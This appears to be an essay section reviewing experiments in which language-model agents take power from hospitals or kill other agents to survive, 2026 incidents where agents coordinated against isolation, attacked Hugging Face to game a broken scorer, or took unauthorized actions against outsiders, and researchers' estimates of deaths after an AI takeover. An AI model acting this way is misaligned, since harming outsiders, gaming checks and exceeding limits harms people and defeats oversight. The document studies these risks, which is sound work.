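In all these tests, the model stands to lose everything if it behaves well, so the results are most relevant to the period before an AI has won, when people can still switch it off.

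### Harm with nothing to gain

In *Survival at Any Cost?*, Mohammadi and Yavari (2025) included a choice in which sparing humans required a smaller sacrifice. Their simulation puts four copies of a language model in a building for 13 turns. Each agent uses one unit of power a turn and shuts down if it runs out. It can draw on a shared battery or take 10 units at a time from a city grid. The agents are told in their instructions that the grid powers hospitals and homes, that taking power from it harms humans directly, and that doing so is forbidden.

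An agent needs 12.5 units to last to the end. The three versions of the simulation differ in what the agents start with:

- **Low:** 10 units each and 10 in the shared battery. All four survive if each draws exactly 2.5 units.
- **Medium:** 15 units each, which is already enough.
- **High:** 30 units each, more than twice what they need.

In the high version, taking power from the hospitals does not improve an agent's chance of survival. If the agent gave the patients any weight at all and its only other goal were to survive, it would leave the grid alone.

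Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small Gemini model rarely used the grid, even in the low-power version. But Qwen 2.5 72B used it an average of 19.7 times per simulation in the high-power version and 31.3 times in the low-power one. A DeepSeek model's average rose from 18 to 21 between the same two versions. Five of the 11 models changed their behavior significantly with the amount of power available, and the other six behaved much the same throughout.

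Scarcity made some models behave worse, but it is more surprising how often they did harm without it. They may have given the patients no weight. Or they may have valued power beyond what they needed, perhaps because their instructions described survival as "maintaining your personal power". Or they may have treated the hospitals as part of the background in a game. No patient ever appeared in the simulation, and nothing happened in it when an agent took the patients' electricity.

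Mohammadi and Yavari also tried to make the agents behave better, most simply by adding a few sentences to the instructions saying that the agent would feel guilty after using the grid and satisfied after sharing power. These sentences work a little like a small concern, and their effect in the three versions is the closest these studies come to testing the rule directly. The table gives the share of turns in which agents took power from the grid.

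| Model and starting power | Ordinary instructions | With the added sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B, high | 37% | 3% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, medium | 53% | 11% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, low | 60% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, high | 47% | 5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, medium | 65% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, low | 69% | 16% |

The sentences removed more than 90 percent of the harm when Qwen had plenty of power, but only about a third when it was short of power. You would expect this if the sentences gave the model a slight reason to spare the patients, enough to outweigh a useless gain but often too weak to outweigh a threat to its survival. Gemini followed the pattern less closely, since the sentences removed 89 percent of the harm when it had plenty of power and 77 percent when it was short.

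A stronger method worked better under pressure. The simulation tracked each agent's "guilt" as a number that jumped when the agent used the grid, and told the agent when the number was high. In the low version, Qwen used the grid an average of 3.9 times with this system and a written memory of past offenses, and 20.8 times with the added sentences alone. Mohammadi and Yavari noticed that agents with only the added sentences sometimes planned to do harm first and make up for it later.

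The experiment tested these remedies on only two models, with ten runs in each condition, and all 11 of its models are now old. It used less than $30 of computing, so it would be fairly easy to repeat with newer models and a wider range of cases, including ones where sparing people takes almost nothing.

When power was scarce, the models that left the grid alone still survived only about half the time. They could all have survived by sharing the battery equally, but almost no agent of any model gave power to another.

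### Two agents and no food

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, studied how models treat one another. They adapted Sugarscape, a simulation in which agents gather food on a grid. In their version, language models control the agents, which can share energy, reproduce, or kill a neighbor and take its energy. The instructions describe these actions and state that an agent without energy dies, but don't tell the agents to survive.

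With plenty of food, agents reproduced and shared without being asked. GPT-4o agents shared often but occasionally attacked and killed others, even without extreme scarcity. Masumori and Ikegami then placed two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. An agent that stays still uses one unit a step, so killing the other immediately could roughly double its remaining time.

GPT-4o attacked in 83 percent of these trials, and two Gemini models attacked in half of theirs. Three other OpenAI models and two Claude models never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave energy away in 83 percent of trials, although it was going to run out of energy itself.

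GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83 to 17 percent when one added sentence told it that it was a player in a simulation game. Masumori and Ikegami take this as a sign that its aggression reflected a real survival instinct and not a strategy for winning a game. It could equally mean that the model was continuing whatever kind of story the instructions suggested. The figures also seem to come from only about six trials in each condition. If so, a difference that large would arise by chance about 8 percent of the time.

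Another of their experiments makes a general survival instinct less likely. They told agents to fetch treasure from beyond a patch of poison and warned them that the poison would soon kill them. GPT-4o went for the treasure in only a third of trials, but Gemini-2.5-Pro did so every time, even though it had killed a neighbor in half of its trials to live a little longer. Gemini's behavior seems to have depended more on the situation than on any settled preference for staying alive.

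This makes the results less useful for predicting what an advanced AI would do. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that the models learned to favor survival from human writing, the same source that others hope will make AIs kind to us. But if a single sentence can start or stop the killing, these models don't yet have a stable concern or indifference that would carry over to a situation as unusual as having taken over the world.

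### Agents that harmed outsiders in 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents harmed or tried to harm outsiders during tests of the agents' hacking skills. These incidents were not designed as experiments, so they had no comparison group, but they involved real outsiders and agents much more capable than those in the studies above.

In the larger incident, agents run by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, over several days. METR, an organization that evaluates advanced AI, investigated with help from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in July. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

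The agents had no apparent quarrel with Hugging Face. Many had a task that a mistake in the test had made impossible, and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. METR concluded that they attacked mainly to learn how the program that scored them worked. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a short summary of the findings, also lists this as the most common reason agents gave in their own reasoning.

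OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so only a small percentage joined the attack. But most of the others never found the message board where the agents were coordinating. Of 533 agents that had been using it for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 percent soon took part.

METR reports that agents recognized the attack as unethical and outside their task but joined anyway, because they thought it would help with the shared effort to trick the scorer and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". The SafeLife agents failed differently, since they couldn't have known that anything was wrong.

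Some agents also risked failing their own task to get information for the others, though most agents wouldn't give up a better chance of a passing score to spare an outside company. The agents all wanted the same information, and helping one another was a good way to get it. An indifferent agent that expected to benefit from the group's work might have done the same, so this behavior doesn't show that AIs care about one another and not about us.

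The harm was also much less serious than killing anyone. METR's investigation didn't cover whether the agents would have done anything worse in other circumstances, or how their training had led to this behavior. The investigators had six days to review more than a thousand very long transcripts and relied heavily on AI agents to read them, so the counts are approximate.

The second incident took place at the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), its researchers ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs. The other five models took none.

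AISI concluded that the agents acted this way to complete the challenge. The most serious attempts failed, partly because a person noticed them, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. It also hadn't told them to leave outsiders alone, because it hadn't thought models with safety training would need the instruction.

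In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond its limits, so sparing outsiders would have meant giup its whole task. But AISI found the same behavior in some runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the challenge as intended. Those runs came closer than anything else in either incident to testing whether an agent would spare people when that meant giving up little, and the agent didn't spare them. They would be stronger evidence of indifference if AISI knew that the agent understood it was dealing with real people, but its analysis of that question has given mixed results so far.

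## Researchers' estimates of human deaths after an AI takeover

No experiment or historical record can show how likely people are to die after an AI takeover, so all published figures are guesses. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that there is no scientific way to work out the odds, and defines "p(doom)" as insiders' shorthand for a person's best guess at the chance of an AI catastrophe.

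A p(doom) usually combines the chance that AIs take over with the chance that people die in a takeover. Someone with a p(doom) of 20 percent might think a takeover is unlikely but always fatal, or likely but usually survivable. Only estimates that assume a takeover has happened are relevant to whether an AI would spare people.

### Greenblatt's calculation

Ryan Greenblatt gives one of the few estimates with a full breakdown in his 2025 notes for Redwood Research. If misaligned AIs took over, he would expect about half of all living people to die, with a 25 percent chance of extinction. He calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative. His reasoning has six steps:

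1. He gives an 85 percent chance that the AIs have at least a small motive to keep people alive, either because they care slightly or because outsiders would pay them.
2. He sees about a 20 percent chance that a small motive isn't enough, for example because the AIs are impatient or in a race. That leaves 0.85 × 0.80 = 68 percent, which he rounds to 70.
3. He sees perhaps a 30 percent chance of a much larger motive, worth more than a thousandth of the AIs' resources. This would usually overcome the obstacles, so he lowers the 20 percent to about 15. The chance that the motive exists and is enough rises to 0.85 × 0.85 = 72 percent.
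4. He allows a little for AIs that don't want fast industrial expansion. He ends up with a 25 percent chance that expansion kills a large fraction of people, including a 15 percent chance that it kills everyone. On average, it kills about 30 percent of people.
5. He adds an 8 percent chance that AIs kill many people because they actively want to, including a 4 percent chance of extinction.
6. If expansion doesn't kill everyone, he expects the takeover itself to kill about 25 percent of people on average, with a 5 percent chance of extinction.

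He doesn't show how he combined these figures, but treating the three causes of death as independent gives nearly the same totals. The chance of extinction is 1 − 0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95, or about 22 percent, which he seems to have rounded up. On average, about 70 percent of people would survive industrial expansion, 75 percent the takeover, and 93 percent active hostility, assuming that hostility kills 70 percent of people in the cases where it kills many but not all. Multiplying these rates gives 49 percent who survive all three, so about 51 percent would be expected to die.

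### Which guesses matter most

The table shows how changing one input affects the results. It assumes a 90% chance that AIs with no motive to spare people kill everyone through industrial expansion, which fits Greenblatt's figures well.

| Change to Greenblatt's inputs | Chance of extinction | Expected share of people who die |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 50% |
| Chance of no motive doubles, to 30% | 35% | 58% |
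| Chance that a motive isn't enough doubles, to 30% | 24% | 56% |
| Deaths from active hostility double | 26% | 54% |
| Deaths from the takeover itself double | 27% | 67% |
| Chance of a motive falls to 35% | 63% | 76% |
| Chance of a motive falls to 12.5% | 81% | 87% |

Doubling the chance that the AI has no motive to spare humans raises the risk of extinction the most, while doubling the deaths during the takeover raises expected deaths the most. But people's estimates of the chance of having no such motive differ by much more than a factor of two, so it affects the results most in practice.

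The last row comes from a reader who replied to Greenblatt's Redwood Research notes. The reader accepted the structure of the argument but couldn't put the chance that AIs would care even "a little bit" above 10 to 15 percent. The reader assigned about 1 percent to preferences from training, 1 percent to trade with humans in other branches of the quantum multiverse, and 5 to 10 percent to trade with aliens.

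The reader gave so little weight to training because developers who had made an AI care about people properly would probably have prevented the takeover too. This is a good reason to expect less concern for people from AIs that take over than from AIs in general. It is a weaker reason if a little concern can arise by accident, as Greenblatt believes. He thinks AIs are reasonably likely to acquire some respect for what people want even if companies do only commercially useful alignment work.

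The reader also described an AI that loses one unit of value for each person it kills and gains 1,000 units from each star it uses, so killing eight billion people would be as bad for it as losing eight million stars. The reader gave this as an example of an AI that would slow its expansion to keep people alive, but a month's delay would lose it at least 15 billion stars, so it would let them die. Greenblatt counts a motive as small but sufficient only if the AI would actually give up something like a billionth or a trillionth of its resources. Someone could be nearly certain that an AI would mind killing people and still doubt that it would give up that much to avoid it.

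Greenblatt's first input also depends heavily on outsiders. In comments on the forum copy of his Redwood Research notes, he later gave a 35 percent chance that AIs would themselves care enough to use more than a ten-billionth of their resources to keep people alive. He gave a 75 percent chance that trade would give them enough reason to do so, provided they cared about trading with agents they could never contact and nobody offered more for a different outcome. If the two were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.65 × 0.25, or 84 percent, close to his original 85 percent.

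Without payment from outsiders, only the 35 percent would remain, and the chance of extinction would be about 63 percent. Greenblatt's estimate is therefore much less hopeful for anyone who doubts, as Soares does, that such payers exist. Greenblatt also agreed that the two chances are correlated, since both depend on how common kindness is among powerful beings. The chance that at least one comes true is therefore lower than 84 percent.

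Greenblatt's estimate of deaths during the takeover also has little support. He says he was moderately persuaded by the argument that human coups usually kill a small fraction of a country's people. Commenters objected that coup leaders want people to rule over, while an AI might not. Greenblatt replied that rulers who get their income from minerals need very few citizens, and that keeping a coup bloodless is still often the best strategy. The comparison makes mass killing seem less certain, but we can't use it to judge whether a takeover would kill 10 percent of people or 50 percent.

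### Other estimates

Christiano and Greenblatt gave estimates in the 2023 comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*. The philosopher William MacAskill gave one in May 2026, in the comments on Hutchinson's forum post *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (2026). A critic of Greenblatt's notes posted a detailed alternative the same year.

| Who and when | What they assume has happened | Estimate |
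|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2023 | AI takeover | About 50% for billions of deaths |
| Greenblatt, 2023 | Misaligned AI takeover | 50% that over 99% of people die, and 33% that everyone does |
| Greenblatt, later edit | Misaligned AI takeover | 40% that over half die, and 20% that over 99% do |
| Greenblatt, 2025 | Misaligned AI takeover | 25% for extinction; 50% of people die on average |
| MacAskill, 2026 | AI disempowers humanity | Under 50%, perhaps 20% or less, that the species ends by 2100 |
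| Greenblatt's critic, 2026 | AI takeover | About 89% of people die on average |

Greenblatt has revised his estimates more than once, and the size of the changes suggests that even the most careful of these numbers are uncertain. While discussing his 2023 estimate, he said he already felt that the chance of over 99 percent of people dying was closer to one in three than to one in two. After publishing the 2025 notes, he raised the chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of people from about 25 to 35 percent. He also put the chance of something "effectively like extinction" at about 25 percent. If that figure also covers only industrial expansion, adding his other causes gives a total of about 32 percent.

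Yudkowsky and Soares expect nearly everyone to die but haven't broken that expectation down in the same way. In the comments under Soares's post, Carl Shulman said that Yudkowsky had claimed on podcasts, with near-certainty, that we will all be killed. Soares replied there that every plausible future he saw for humanity passed through something he would count "pretty squarely" as death. He gave a low probability to people surviving in the solar system with their technology permanently limited. But he wasn't highly confident in ruling out some small future for people in an alien zoo or on an asteroid turned into a computer.

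MacAskill's figure looks close to Greenblatt's, but it covers a wider set of cases. He thinks that in most cases where people lose power to AI, they feel fairly happy about it, whereas Greenblatt considers only misaligned AIs that seize power. A peaceful handover is less likely to kill people. MacAskill's main argument is that the AI would give up very little by sparing people. He estimates that present civilization uses one ten-trillionth of the solar system's resources. He adds that only a tiny fraction of AIs need to care, and that they could do so out of nostalgia or because of promises they made to win human allies.

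Linch, another commenter on Hutchinson's post, thought it more plausible that a takeover would kill under 5 percent or over 95 percent of people than something like 35 percent. This needn't conflict with Greenblatt's average. If a takeover had an even chance of killing nobody or everybody, the expected share of people killed would be 50 percent, even though neither outcome would kill half of humanity.

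Greenblatt's critic also expects an extreme outcome, for several reasons. People who saw the oceans about to boil would fight back, so the AI would either lose early or have a reason to exterminate them. Armies, hospitals and power grids protect people fairly well until they fail, and deaths can then rise very quickly. The critic also compares a takeover to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, although about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

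The argument about failing defenses is the best of these, because people in cities depend on the same few systems for food, water and power. The airliner is a poor comparison because its passengers all crash together, while people are spread across the planet and some live far from anything an AI would need early on.

The critic's figure of 89 percent also depends on which cases count as takeovers. The critic gives a 29 percent chance that superintelligence kills everyone or leaves only a tiny remnant in captivity, an 8 percent chance that it kills between 1 and 99 percent of people, and a 63 percent chance that it kills less than 1 percent. If only the first two groups are takeovers and half of the people die in the second, the average share of people killed in a takeover is (29 + 4) ÷ 37, or 89 percent. This calculation excludes takeovers that kill almost nobody. If they made up 10 of the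 remaining 63 percentage points, the average would fall to 33 ÷ 47, or 70 percent.

### What counts as death, and by when

In his Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt would count people as dead if an AI rewired their brains to make them approve of it. He counts humanity as extinct if the takeover leaves every human dead within 300 years. He excludes cases where people make an informed choice to die out, and he doesn't count humans whom an AI creates later as survivors. He has since said that he imagined most of the deaths happening within a few years of the takeover, while extinction might take much longer.

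Whether humanity counts as extinct can depend on the time limit. Suppose an AI took over in 2035, harmed nobody, but allowed no more births. People born just before the takeover would be in their mid-sixties in 2100, so the species would have survived by MacAskill's wording. It would be extinct by Greenblatt's 2025 definition, because everyone would be dead well before 2335. In 2023, Greenblatt explicitly didn't count an AI that let everyone live out a normal lifespan as killing anyone, so there would be no deaths by that definition.

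Estimates of extinction risk also depend on how captive survivors are counted. If an AI kept 1,000 people in a space station and let everyone else die, more than 99.9999 percent of humanity would be dead. Greenblatt wouldn't call this extinction, but his critic groups it with extinction. Expected deaths are a better measure here because they are almost the same whether or not the last thousand people survive.

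The longest argument in the comments on the Redwood Research notes was about uploads. Greenblatt counts uploading someone without consent as a death unless the person would accept it on reflection. One commenter thought an AI would rather store people's minds than keep their bodies alive, because more kinds of buyer might want stored minds and the AI could always restore people later. Greenblatt answered that keeping people physically alive takes only slightly more resources, and that an AI with any wish to respect people's preferences would ask first. He didn't expect the treatment of uploads to change his estimates much.

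The estimates could change a great deal if a commenter is right that AIs would upload people without asking. Suppose an AI does this to everyone in half of the cases where Greenblatt expects survivors. If people would accept being uploaded on reflection, the chance of extinction stays at 25 percent. If none of them would, it rises to more than 60 percent. Another commenter pointed out that many religious people would find being uploaded more frightening than an ordinary death. Greenblatt and others agreed that a stored mind that nobody ever runs is as good as dead, though he thinks an AI with any motive to run stored minds would do so because it takes so few resources.

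### What polls have asked

*Quick polls on AGI doom*, a December 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, comes close to asking how likely an AI takeover is to cause mass deaths. It asked readers about the results of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most things. The median probability that AGI would cause mass loss of life was 15 percent, based on twelve responses. The median probability that it would disempower people without mass loss of life was also 15 percent, based on five to seven responses.

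The two figures add up to a 30 percent chance that AIs take control, with mass death in half of those cases. This matches Christiano's estimate but is very weak evidence for it, because the groups were tiny, anyone who read the forum could answer, and some respondents may have included catastrophes in which AI never took control. The person who ran the poll gave 15 percent for mass death and 60 percent for disempowerment without it, which implies mass death in only a fifth of takeovers.

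The poll is more useful as evidence that people mean different things by "doom", so two people who agree about what AI will do can still report very different p(doom)s. The 21 respondents chose the mildest outcome they would still call doom, from a list that ran from a suffering catastrophe to a world where everyone gets richer but inequality grows. About 80 percent of them didn't count disempowerment as doom.

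Larger surveys don't separate the chance of a takeover from the chance that humans die after one. In February 2026, the median estimate among 59 people who work on existential risks was a 25 percent chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The question combined the two outcomes, although one respondent volunteered an estimate below 10 percent for extinction alone.

According to *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?*, the median expert in one set of forecasts gave a 12 percent chance of an AI catastrophe, defined as one that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and a 3 percent chance that AI causes extinction. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of predicting events, gave 2 percent and 0.4 percent. Dividing each group's extinction median by its catastrophe median is crude, but it suggests that both groups expected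 some people to survive in about three-quarters or more of AI catastrophes. But those catastrophes needn't involve a takeover, and the forecasters may have been thinking mostly of accidents or misuse.

According to the same page, Christiano gave a 22 percent chance of AI takeover and a 20 percent chance that most humans die within ten years of AI making human labor obsolete. If half of takeovers killed most people, they would account for 11 of those 20 percentage points. The remaining nine would have to come from other causes, such as wars fought with new weapons.

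### Whether the number matters

Greenblatt writes that people with typical views shouldn't act very differently if they expect a takeover to kill 25 percent of people rather than 90 percent, or if they think extinction is 10 percent likely rather than 90 percent. People would lose control of the future either way, and he thinks that would probably make the future much worse. In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano similarly says the chance of billions of deaths is unacceptably high whether it is 10, 50 or 90 percent.

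This is convincing for the decision whether to risk a takeover at all. Christiano gives a 22 percent chance of takeover, so a typical person's chance of dying in one is 11 percent if half of people die and 20 percent if nine-tenths do. Both figures are far above 1 percent, which was the median answer when *Quick polls on AGI doom* asked a few people for the lowest p(doom) at which developing AGI would be unacceptable.

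It is less convincing for people choosing between problems to work on. Hutchinson says longtermists, who give great weight to the far future, have shifted some attention from extinction to the risk that a few people use AI to seize extreme power. She had concentrated on misaligned AI partly because it seemed more likely than a human tyrant to kill everyone. MacAskill replied that humanity survives in most cases where AI disempowers people, and that AI safety is really about who guides the future. If he is right, her reason for putting misaligned AI ahead of human tyranny is weaker. A high estimate of deaths during the takeover would also strengthen the case for working on defenses against engineered diseases, even if those defenses couldn't stop the AI from winning.

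Shulman also raised the problem of what to tell the public. In his comments on Soares's post, he argued that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. Soares cares more about the galaxies, so he might not think it important whether people survive in a small part of them. But people who hear that AI will almost certainly kill everyone take it literally. Shulman thought that saying this while knowing it was false would be deceptive, even if it persuaded people to worry about a real danger. He compared it to climate activists falsely saying that missing the next emissions target would soon kill every human.

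Soares denied that he was misleading anyone. In his post, he argued only that an AI with no concern for people would kill them, and he believed on other grounds that AIs wouldn't have that concern. He agreed that he shouldn't say "humanity will die" if he meant that people would be confined to the solar system. But he didn't think he had to mention restoration by aliens or other exotic afterlives whenever he warned of death, since people who believe in heaven don't mention it when they warn their friends about lethal dangers. He also doubted that most people, after reflection, would care mainly about themselves and their families.

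Soares's defense works for the more exotic possibilities, such as aliens one day rebuilding people from a scan, which would reassure few listeners. It doesn't address Shulman's point about ordinary survival. People would want to know if they and their children had an even chance of living through a takeover, and several researchers who have thought carefully about it put the odds at about that. Someone who thinks those researchers are wrong can honestly say that everyone will die, but should add that this is a disputed judgment about what AIs will want.
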